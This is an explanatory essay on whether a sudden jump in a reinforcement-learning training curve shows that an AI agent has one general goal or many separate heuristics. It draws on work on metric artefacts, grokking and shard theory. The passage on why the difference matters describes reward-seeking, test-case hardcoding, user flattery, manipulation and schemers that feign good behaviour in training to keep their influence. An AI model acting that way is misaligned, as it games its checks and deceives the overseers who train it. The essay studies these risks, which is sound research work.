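# Why a sudden jump in a training curve cannot show whether an AI agent has one general goal or many separate heuristics

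## What do the two hypotheses claim, and what does a training curve show?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by having it attempt tasks. A grader scores each outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. AI companies now use this method at large scale on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Agents often improve unevenly. An agent may fail at most of its tasks for thousands of rounds and then, within a short stretch, begin to succeed at most of them.

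One explanation for a sudden jump in a training curve is that the agent used to rely on separate heuristics and now has a general goal of succeeding at whatever task it faces. Another is that it has more heuristics, or better ones. These two kinds of agent could behave identically on the training tasks but differently on new ones, so it matters which explanation is true and whether the jump is much evidence for either.

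### How rewards shape an agent

An environment is one task setting in which the agent acts and gets a score, such as a code repository with a bug to fix. When the agent is a language model, the scorer is most often a second model that imitates human ratings, according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). For coding and mathematics, developers can instead use an outcome reward, which for a program is 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, regardless of how the agent wrote it.

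The simplest algorithm for turning scores into learning is REINFORCE, which *The Mathematics of Teaching Machines to Think* derives from scratch. Write $\pi_\theta(g)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $g$, and $R(g)$ for the reward. The direction in which to move the parameters to raise the average reward $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(g)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(g)\right]$$

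The algorithm samples a response, computes its reward, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the response's log-probability, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the resulting direction. This makes a response with reward 1 more probable, while a response with reward 0 has no effect on the update.

An outcome reward depends on the result, not on the computation that produced it. If an agent that inferred what the grader checks and an agent that matched a familiar pattern write the same working program, both earn a reward of 1. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that designers of neural networks specify how a model learns, not what it learns. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the solution a model learns can depend heavily on which strategies it happens to explore first, so the reward alone doesn't determine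 what kind of agent training produces.

### What the curve records and what it leaves out

Each round of updating is a training step. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can load and test later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier and later checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. A training curve takes less work to produce. It plots some measured quantity, usually success rate, against training steps.

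Suppose a developer trains an agent for 10,000 steps in 20 environments, with tasks such as repairing code, filling in spreadsheets and booking travel on mock websites. The average success rate rises from 10% to 15% over the first 4,000 steps, reaches 70% by step 4,500, and levels off near 75%. This counts as an abrupt jump because most of the improvement happens within 5% of the run, after a long period of little visible change.

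An S-shaped curve is nothing odd in itself. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the pass rate under reinforcement learning with exactly such a shape:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent so far, $R_0$ the starting rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the halfway point and $B$ the steepness. The invented agent starts at 10% and has a ceiling of 75%. With $B = 2$, going from 15% to 70% would take a twelvefold increase in computation. If every step uses the same amount of computation, $B$ has to be about 42 for the same climb to fit between steps 4,000 and 4,500. The example needs an explanation for why the climb is so narrow, since the curve would bend with either value of $B$.

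Different patterns of success can also produce the same curve, because it plots an average. The agent may have gone from 15% to 70% in every environment, or it may have fully solved three of the 20 environments at step 4,000 and fourteen at step 4,500, failing at the rest each time. The curve also doesn't show how the agent succeeds, or how it performs in held-out environments, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing.

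### The two hypotheses

A heuristic here is a learned rule that produces a behaviour when particular cues are present, without reference to what counts as success. An example is "When an error message names a file, open that file." The hypothesis of *accumulated heuristics* is that good performance comes from many such rules, each tied to its own cues. *Physics of RL* notes that, in the extreme case, an agent could memorise a look-up table of good actions for every training environment.

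The hypothesis of a *unified success drive* is that the agent has a single internal disposition to work out what counts as success in each environment and pursue it. Suppose the invented agent meets a held-out task that looks like all its code-repair tasks, with the same error messages and folder layout, except that the instructions ask for a written diagnosis and forbid any change to the code. An agent made of heuristics will tend to start editing, since all the cues for editing are there, while one with a success drive will tend to write the diagnosis. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known small-scale example of a learned heuristic, in which a game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin.

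In a slightly more general form, the accumulated-heuristics hypothesis predicts that an agent's performance in a new environment depends on how many familiar cues it contains, and that disabling one rule hurts performance only in environments whose cues trigger that rule. The unified-drive hypothesis predicts that the agent will pursue the success condition even when the cues point elsewhere, and that disabling the drive will hurt performance nearly everywhere. Both predictions about the drive assume that the agent can find out what the success condition is and has the skill to meet it, since an unskilled agent would fail even with the drive.

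A general skill can be mistaken for a general goal. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, observes that an AI plays chess well because it has a routine for winning at chess, not because of its overall goal. Planning and inferring what other people think are more general than chess, but they too can serve almost any goal. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which probably generalises very well but isn't reward-seeking. Such a shared capability can raise scores in many environments at once without any change in the agent's goals.

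Reward-seeking is a success drive that aims at whatever the grader will score highly. Højmark and colleagues define it as a matter of degree, measured by how far a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Earning high reward isn't enough to make a model reward-seeking. A success drive could also aim at what the developer intended, and the two drives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards exactly that.

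Real agents may well fall between the two hypotheses. A drive can be confined to some contexts. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that relies on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reasons explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble its training. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, not as a yes-or-no trait. A drive can also sit on top of heuristics, so that the heuristics govern routine behavior and the drive takes over in unfamiliar situations. Or general reasoning can be a tool that one heuristic calls ("if this looks strange, stop and think"). An agent may also have several goal-like aims, none of which covers everything it does.

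For the calculation below, an agent counts as "unified" if the drive determines its behaviour in nearly all environments, including held-out ones. The invented agent would be mixed, and so count as "not unified", if it pursued success in its twelve coding environments but relied on cues in the other eight.

### Wrapper-minds and shards

The two hypotheses build on an older argument about what sort of mind training produces. In a 2022 post, nostalgebraist described a structure that he thought writers on AI risk took for granted, in which a single fixed goal in an outermost loop determines which capabilities the AI uses and when, and nothing inside the AI can revise that goal. He called this structure a wrapper. In the follow-up, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), he argued that such minds are extremely dangerous but not inevitable, and pointed out that people are quite capable without this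 structure.

The claim that an agent has a unified success drive is weaker than the claim that it is a wrapper-mind. The drive need not be permanent, and success need not be what the agent ultimately wants. For example, a wrapper-mind with an unrelated goal could pursue success in training purely as a means to that goal.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the follow-up, gave the standard case for expecting wrapper-minds, though he later added that citing it didn't mean he accepted its relevance. In that case, consistent decision-making seems to imply a wrapper-mind, and optimisation pressure pushes training towards one even if nobody designs it in. Other defenders argue from the diversity of training environments. In a few simple environments, shallow rules do as well as explicit pursuit of a goal and run faster. But as the environments multiply, any fixed set of rules will somewhere lead to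 behaviour the reward doesn't favour. Training corrects the agent each time, and the only design that needs no more correction is one that works out the rewarded goal and pursues it.

The argument's weak point is the word "only". An agent can learn in more detail what the grader rewards without making that its goal, because the extra scenarios may improve its knowledge but not change its aims. Reinforcement also acts only on what the agent tries, so a habit can persist indefinitely if the agent never tries a better alternative. And if "diverse enough" just means "diverse enough to produce a goal-pursuer", the argument assumes its conclusion. These objections leave open the weaker claim that more varied training makes a general drive more likely. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis for reward-seeking, based on a toy mathematical model.

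Shard theory is the main rival hypothesis. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it to explain human values, which they described as influences on decisions that past reinforcement has built up and particular contexts activate. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a friend's smile triggers the brain's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, this creates an influence that favours friendship in similar situations. *shard theory is it true for humans* suggests by analogy that the same might apply to AI, since developers often train it with reinforcement too. Filan (2023), interviewing Pope for a podcast, framed the choice as between coherent optimisation and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

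A shard can involve caring about something and planning for it, so it is not quite a heuristic in the narrow sense above. But both depend on context, and this was the basis of Turner's objection to Nesov in 2022. He asked why anyone should expect a single optimiser with "globally activated goals" when, as far as he could tell, nobody had ever observed one. Højmark and colleagues have since found that, on some coding and alignment tasks, the o3 checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more as training went on. This tendency is broader than a single trick but much narrower than a goal that is active everywhere.

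### Why the difference matters

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* compares three kinds of motivation that could all produce the best-scoring behaviour in training. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or wants to be the pattern that training keeps. A schemer has a different long-term goal and scores well in training to reach deployment with its influence intact. A kludge is a set of narrower aims that happen to fit the training tasks, such as hardcoding test cases and flattering the user. All three would cheat on a test if cheating raised their score. With more capability and in a new setting, a competent reward-seeker has reason to find new ways of getting reward, possibly including manipulation. According to the post, a kludge is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently.

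Most of the worry is about scheming, which people usually think requires a goal that holds across contexts. Behaving well now to gain power later makes sense only if that power will serve the goal the model is pursuing now. *Physics of RL* goes further and treats reward-seeking, whether as an end or as a means, as necessary for deceptive alignment, in which a model feigns good behaviour in training to protect its real goals. A commenter there partly disagrees, arguing that a model could hide its goals only from the evaluations before deployment, without thinking about reward. Either way, a unified drive to succeed would make one ingredient of scheming more plausible, but would not itself be scheming.

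### How much the jump counts for

The shape of the curve and the organisation of the agent are separate matters, so there are four combinations to keep in view.

| | Unified success drive | Accumulated heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt curve** | The drive takes over in most environments within a few hundred steps | Many heuristics start to work at about the same time, or one shared capability makes them all effective |
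| **Gradual curve** | The drive governs a few attempts at first, then more, then most | The agent picks up heuristics a few at a time |

If all four can happen, an abrupt curve proves nothing, but it could still shift the probabilities. The rule for how far is a form of Bayes' theorem:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds measure how likely the hypothesis was before the observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

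Suppose that before seeing the curve, the hypothetical agent's developer gave a unified drive a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that such a jump is 50% likely given a unified drive and 45% likely otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 0.50 / 0.45, or about 1.11. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 0.25 × 1.11, or about 0.28, which is a probability of about 22%. The jump therefore raises the developer's estimate by about two percentage points.

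Even if the 50% were raised to 100%, so that a unified drive always produced a jump, the posterior would reach only 36%. The probability of a jump without a unified drive matters more. With the 50% unchanged, the developer could reach even odds only if that probability were no more than 12.5%. But the absence of a unified drive covers many possibilities, including all the mixed agents, a narrow skill that appears suddenly after long training (grokking is the best-known case), and a pass mark that makes steady improvement look like a jump on the plot.

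## Can the scoring method create a jump that the model did not make?

A pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden because it treats all failures alike. Suppose an agent needs 20 actions to book a trip on a mock travel site, and the grader gives 1 for a correct booking and 0 for anything else. The agent scores 0 whether it gets 12 actions right or 19, so it can learn most of the task while its score stays near zero. A jump that comes from the scoring method, while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, is a metric artefact.

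### Why an all-or-nothing score rises late

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, put this into a formula. They were writing about language models, which produce text in small pieces called tokens, and about "emergent abilities", which large models seem to have and smaller ones seem to lack entirely. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and an error on one token makes an error on the next no more or less likely. The chance of getting two tokens right is $p \times p$, and the chance of getting all $L$ of them right is

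$$\text{accuracy} = p^L$$

The same formula works for an agent that has to get $L$ actions right. With 20 actions:

| Chance of getting one action right | Average number of wrong actions | Chance of a perfect attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Suppose a task takes $L = 20$ actions and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Raising $p$ from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a perfect attempt, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 15. The average number of wrong actions, $L(1-p)$, falls by 0.2 in both cases. If $p$ rises steadily, a plot of perfect attempts will stay nearly flat for a long time and then climb, even though the number of mistakes falls at a constant rate.

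Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false for real text. It is also false for agents, since a wrong click may cause later steps to fail, or the agent may notice the mistake and go back. When mistakes are concentrated in a few attempts, more attempts are perfect than $p^L$ predicts, and the curve bends less sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which earlier papers had credited with a sudden ability to do arithmetic. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only an exactly correct answer counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. On that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

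They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed signs of emergence. In a separate list that another researcher had annotated by hand, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option its highest probability. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and the jumps were mostly missing from the other scores, so the high percentage is not simply due to a lack of other metrics.

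All this evidence compares models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one training run. The formula carries over to training steps, because it doesn't matter to the arithmetic why $p$ went up. But it can't explain every jump. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\ln(\text{accuracy}) = L \times (-\ln p)$$

and $-\ln p$ is close to the error rate per action when errors are rare. As the invented agent's success rate went from 10% to 15%, then 70%, then 75%, its value of $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$ went from 2.30 to 1.90, then 0.36, then 0.29. Whatever the value of $L$, this means that the error rate per action fell by about a sixth before the jump, by about four-fifths during it and by about a fifth after it.

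With 20 actions per task, $p$ would have gone from 0.89 to 0.91, then to 0.98, then 0.99. So most of the improvement per action also happened within 5% of the run. All-or-nothing scoring may have exaggerated the jump but didn't create it, at least if the 20 environments are similar enough to share a single $p$.

In reinforcement learning, the score is often also the reward. Under REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts learns only from that success. As successes become more common, the agent has more to learn from, so an all-or-nothing reward can make learning speed up. Rescoring the checkpoints with partial credit wouldn't remove the resulting jump, because the agent itself changed quickly.

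### Thresholds, test sets, axes and checkpoints

A pass mark below 100% has a similar effect. Suppose an agent's programs face 20 tests each, and every program has the same chance of passing each test, independently of the others. If that chance rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the average share of tests passed rises by the same amounts. But if a program needs to pass 16 of the 20 tests, the share of programs that pass rises from 5% to 24%, 63% and 96%. A developer can check for this by plotting the average share of tests passed next to the share of programs that pass every test. The DELTA experiments on programming problems used both kinds of score.

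Schaeffer and colleagues produced a threshold jump on purpose. They trained small networks of various sizes to compress and reconstruct images, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly with network size. They then counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff. With some cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as network size increased.

Small test sets can hide the early part of a gradual rise. An agent with a true success rate of 0.5% will fail all of 100 test tasks about 61% of the time. If its success rate doubles every thousand training steps, the first few doublings may not show up, and the later ones will look like a sudden jump from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found some evidence of this in GPT-3. When they generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest models did better than chance.

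Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci object in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that the plot for this result has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle. They have a point, since more test data can show that the small models had some ability without making the later rise smaller.

A logarithmic horizontal axis can make steady improvement look sudden, because it gives every tenfold increase in training steps the same width. Suppose success rises in a straight line from 0 to 75% over 10,000 steps. If the axis runs from step 10 to step 10,000, the curve stays below 7.5% for the first two-thirds of the plot and rises almost entirely in the last third. A developer who wants to claim that a change was abrupt in training time should plot it against evenly spaced steps.

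Widely spaced checkpoints can also make steady improvement look like a jump. If the developer had tested the invented agent only at steps 0, 5,000 and 10,000, the plot would show a rise from 10% to over 70% between two neighbouring points, whether the agent had improved suddenly or steadily between them. The GPT-3 comparison had a severe version of this problem, because OpenAI offered only four models at the time and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

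Anyone who looks through enough plots will find a jump in one of them. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench combines at least 220 tasks with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, so some combinations could look emergent by chance. Choosing the most dramatic curve from 20 environments repeats this mistake on a smaller scale.

### When averaging hides real jumps

A smooth curve can also be misleading. If twenty rats each master a maze within a single session, and each does so in a different session, their average score rises by five percentage points per session even though no rat improved gradually.

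According to *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022), psychologists noticed this problem in the 1930s. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam analysed the learning curves of individual animals and found abrupt, step-like rises that the group averages had smoothed away. The problem is worse when learning means discovering a rule. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains that the average then mixes participants who have found the rule with those who haven't, and may describe neither group.

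Averaging over time can hide a jump even in one animal. A mouse may improve rapidly halfway through a session, but a single score for the session won't show it. Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest lining up the animals' curves at the point where each one first reaches a set level of performance, rather than at the start of training. The same would work for environments, although lining up noisy curves at a high score that each first reached by chance can create a false jump.

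The test conditions also matter. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe experiments in which mice learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. The experimenters mixed in some trials without water. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better in those trials than in the ordinary ones, possibly because thirst and exploration interfered less. The learning curve for the same mice was therefore fast or slow depending on which trials the experimenters plotted.

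The psychologist Harris, however, fitted curves to the responses of individual rats and found that responding often started late and then rose fairly gradually rather than in a step. An equally good fit came from a model in which learning builds up from the start but the rat responds only once that learning passes a threshold. So even a real delay in behaviour can come from gradual learning.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that averaging also hides jumps within a single neural network. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that the network either has a given skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful more often than others. In the model, the share of examples that need the $k$-th most common skill is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant,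 and the network learns the most common skills first. Once it has learned $n$ of them, the error it could still get rid of comes from the skills it lacks:

$$\text{remaining error} \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This quantity falls smoothly as $n$ grows, even though each skill is learned all at once. To get a training curve, Michaud and colleagues assume that a skill half as common takes twice as many steps to learn. The error remaining after $S$ training steps is then proportional to $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, which also falls smoothly.

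Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network received 100 binary digits and had to work out whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. On any one subtask the error stayed level and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, and the total error declined smoothly. The pattern was less clear-cut in real language models of different sizes. Prediction of some tokens improved abruptly at one size, but for most tokens the improvement came at several sizes.

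An agent could therefore learn many heuristics, each suddenly, and still have a gradual training curve. The curve is smooth only because the agent learns the skills at different times, which happens in this model because some skills are useful more often than others. If a developer used 20 environments equally often, and each needed one skill of about the same difficulty, then on the same assumptions the agent would learn the skills at close to the same time. Its average score would jump even though it had no general goal.

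### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested checkpoints from training runs, so their evidence is more directly relevant to training curves. They trained three language models of different sizes on trillions of tokens and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Performance improved from the beginning on eight of twelve benchmarks. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, performance stayed at chance until the model's loss, or average prediction error, had fallen to about 2.2.

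Du and colleagues tested whether the scoring was responsible by rescoring the exam questions with two continuous measures. The threshold remained when they used the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear in some of Google's LaMDA models by switching to this score. In Du and colleagues' models, the Brier score began to fall before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers but no better at finding the right ones.

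This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the long flat stretch. It is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, since Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually after the threshold. They also plot performance against loss rather than training steps, and loss usually falls more slowly as training goes on.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) give a different reply in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained the same kind of model many times with different random seeds, which determine the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly couldn't. The clusters remained when they replaced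 exact accuracy with a continuous measure of error, the loss on the answer token the model predicted worst.

On this account, both sides of the dispute are partly right. A model either has the skill or doesn't, and a continuous score still shows the difference. But as models get larger, the share of seeds that succeed rises gradually. Someone who trains one model at each size will see a sudden jump if the results happen to move from the lower cluster to the upper one, and a smooth trend if they don't. Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, so their result doesn't directly concern the shape of a single training run. But it suggests that a developer should repeat the run with other seeds before treating a jump as a regular feature of the training setup.

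Some of the remaining disagreement is about what deserves partial credit. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 is only one token away from the correct one but is off by 7,000, so token edit distance may track how much an answer looks right more than how well the model can add. They also list tasks on which sharp jumps persist even with partial credit, including one about the elements of the periodic table and one that involves translating between French and English.

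The evidence is still mixed. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of thousands of models from a public leaderboard, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But a curve fitted across so many models may hide individual jumps, just as an average over rats can. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in the internals of models during single training runs. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour come from real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. In some controlled experiments, many components developed gradually and a sharp change appeared only in their combined effect.

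A developer can still check a particular run by rescoring closely spaced checkpoints with a relevant continuous measure and a large test set. If the jump remains, the agent's performance did change quickly. The jump still doesn't show what the agent learned, which could be something mundane. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a language model, then trained the whole model further on a mix of news text and exam questions. The resulting models' scores formed two clusters, and the lower one consisted of models that hadn't learned to answer in multiple-choice format.

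In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Every training example fitted both a general rule based on grammatical structure and a simpler, shallow rule based on word order. With one of the training mixtures, most of the larger models learned the structural rule and some learned the word-order rule, and the two groups remained distinct under a continuous score. To find out which rule a model had learned, the researchers had to test it on new sentences for which the two rules give different answers.

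## Why can one narrow skill appear suddenly?

A jump that remains after rescoring may still come from learning just one narrow skill. The best-studied example is grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training examples early on but only much later begins to answer new examples correctly. Researchers have found that some of these networks compute a single kind of sum and contain nothing that could count as a goal.

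### A network that learns one sum

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in missing table entries. One table held the results of division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock face with 97 hours. The network received each number as an abstract symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. Trained on half the table, it got nearly all of those entries right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

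Those figures are clearer evidence of a long delay than of an abrupt change, because accuracy could have climbed slowly over the last 900,000 steps. The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of ways to rearrange five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing one more percentage point of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training entries and on new ones rose more or less together.

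Grokking doesn't depend on arithmetic, or even on neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, which fits a straight line or plane to data.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do addition modulo 113 and examined its internal workings. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

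The finished network adds by rotating. Picture a dial with 113 marks. The network represents a number $a$ by an angle $wa$, where $w$ is a whole multiple of 1/113 of a full turn, and it stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers using an identity from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The result describes the angle of the sum. Angles repeat after a full turn, so sums that differ by a multiple of the modulus have the same angle. For each possible answer $c$, the network computes a score that depends on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. With one value of $w$, some wrong answers would score almost as high. The network uses five values, called its key frequencies, and the five cosines peak together only at the right answer.

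Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's computation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the key frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could check how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, quantities that can reveal learning before performance improves. The restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the rotation method would do alone. The excluded loss is the error when those frequencies are removed. Both changed steadily while accuracy on new pairs was still flat.

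Nanda and colleagues divide the training run into three phases. The network memorises the training pairs, then builds the rotation method alongside the memorised answers, and finally loses the memorised answers. The jump in accuracy comes in the last phase, after the network has learned the general method.

### Why the switch comes late

The network already gets every training pair right, so it isn't obvious why it should go on to learn anything else. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this by weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large parameters. With weight decay of strength $\alpha$, training minimises

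$$\text{prediction error} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the parameters. Suppose the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both fit the training data. One memorises and the other generalises. The prediction error keeps falling as the network's answers become more confident, but more confidence requires larger parameters. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with small parameters. When the general circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one. The delay arises if the general circuit is also slower to learn.

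Varma and colleagues built a toy version in which each circuit is a fixed look-up table and training changes only its strength. On a new example, the general circuit supports the right answer with strength $w_G$ and the memorising circuit supports a wrong answer with strength $w_M$. The toy network answers correctly exactly when $w_G > w_M$, so its accuracy flips when one strength overtakes the other, even if both change smoothly. When Varma and colleagues made the general circuit less efficient, the error on new examples never fell. When they let both circuits learn equally fast, the delay disappeared.

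The explanation also led to predictions about real networks. A memorising circuit has to store more as the training set grows, so it becomes less efficient, while a general circuit doesn't need to change. At some critical training set size, the two should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues took a network that had already grokked, continued its training on a much smaller set, and saw it go back to memorising, which they called ungrokking. Near the critical size they found networks that improved late but only partly, in one case to 83% accuracy. Explanations of training curves rarely predict new phenomena that are later observed, so these results are good evidence for the explanation in these networks.

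Pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay, doesn't explain every case of grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some such pressure, but Power and colleagues got their most dramatic delay with no weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, October 2026) solves a very simple model exactly and shows that it can grok without weight decay if the useful feature is faint compared with the noise. The model quickly fits the training data using noise and slowly learns the useful feature. Too much weight decay can stop it from reaching the target accuracy. Gning and Dohmatob conclude that similar learning curves can come from different mechanisms, so even a complete explanation of one jump may not apply to the next.

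### Can a progress measure give warning of a jump?

Even if learning is gradual underneath, a jump is hard to predict. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. For example, Nanda and colleagues could track the key frequencies only because they knew which five the network would end up using.

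A progress measure can also mislead. An earlier version of *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) presented one measure, based on how many of a network's units share the same strongest frequency, as a cause of grokking and its earliest predictor. The revised version withdrew the causal claim because the experiment had never manipulated the supposed cause. It also reported that the measure's lead over grokking did not distinguish grokking from memorisation, and that the time at which the units came to share a strongest frequency was only weakly related to the time of grokking.

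Memorising and generalising may be less distinct than the three phases suggest. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the solution that overfits early in training is a distorted version of the rotation method. On this account, the network later repairs a method it already has.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested for hidden change during the flat stretch of training. They took checkpoints from that stretch, briefly raised or lowered the weight decay, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalised. In one example, the network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Before about epoch 5,000, the size and direction of the change in weight decay had no consistent effect. Starting around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, more weight decay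 reliably brought generalisation forward and less delayed it, although accuracy on new examples was still at chance and would not reach 95% until after epoch 9,000. They saw the same reorganisation in three tasks, across 70 runs selected for a clear plateau and jump.

Existing progress measures would have given little warning in Lin and Wang's main task, which was to tell whether two numbers are both odd or both even. When they adapted the restricted loss to this task, it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary error on new examples did. Their own method reveals a change much earlier, but it requires thousands of extra training runs from saved checkpoints, and the researchers must know when each run eventually generalises.

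A more general approach, which doesn't require knowing the finished algorithm, is to measure what a network represents separately from how it uses it. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) split each network into its last layer, which produces the answer, and everything before it. During the plateau, the earlier layers were slowly arranging the examples in a way that would support correct answers, while the last layer was tuned to the training data. Chou and colleagues also re-examined a case of grokking on handwritten digits that Liu and colleagues had reported, and concluded that an unusual training setup had damaged the network's representations early on, making the apparent late discovery an artefact of that setup.

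All these examples involve a network that has memorised a fixed training set, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning usually generates new attempts during training. But a plateau can occur without memorisation. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small network to add neighbouring numbers in a list and gave it new lists at every step, so it performed practically the same on old and new data. The error still stayed high for a while and then dropped. During the plateau, the network was gradually learning which numbers in the list to attend to.

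Gopalani and Hu then changed this process directly. Multiplying the network's attention to the relevant numbers by ten shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by a half or a fifth lengthened it. This is stronger evidence than a curve that happens to rise early, because they altered the supposed cause and the timing of the jump changed.

### Why learning from reward starts slowly

Reinforcement learning has its own reason for long waits, and a small calculation is enough to show it. Suppose an agent either produces a certain behaviour, with probability $p$, and earns a reward of 1, or doesn't and earns 0. A single adjustable number $z$, called a logit, sets the probability:

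$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The average reward is then $p$ itself. REINFORCE changes $z$ in proportion to the slope of the average reward, which is $p(1-p)$. With a suitable unit of time,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)$$

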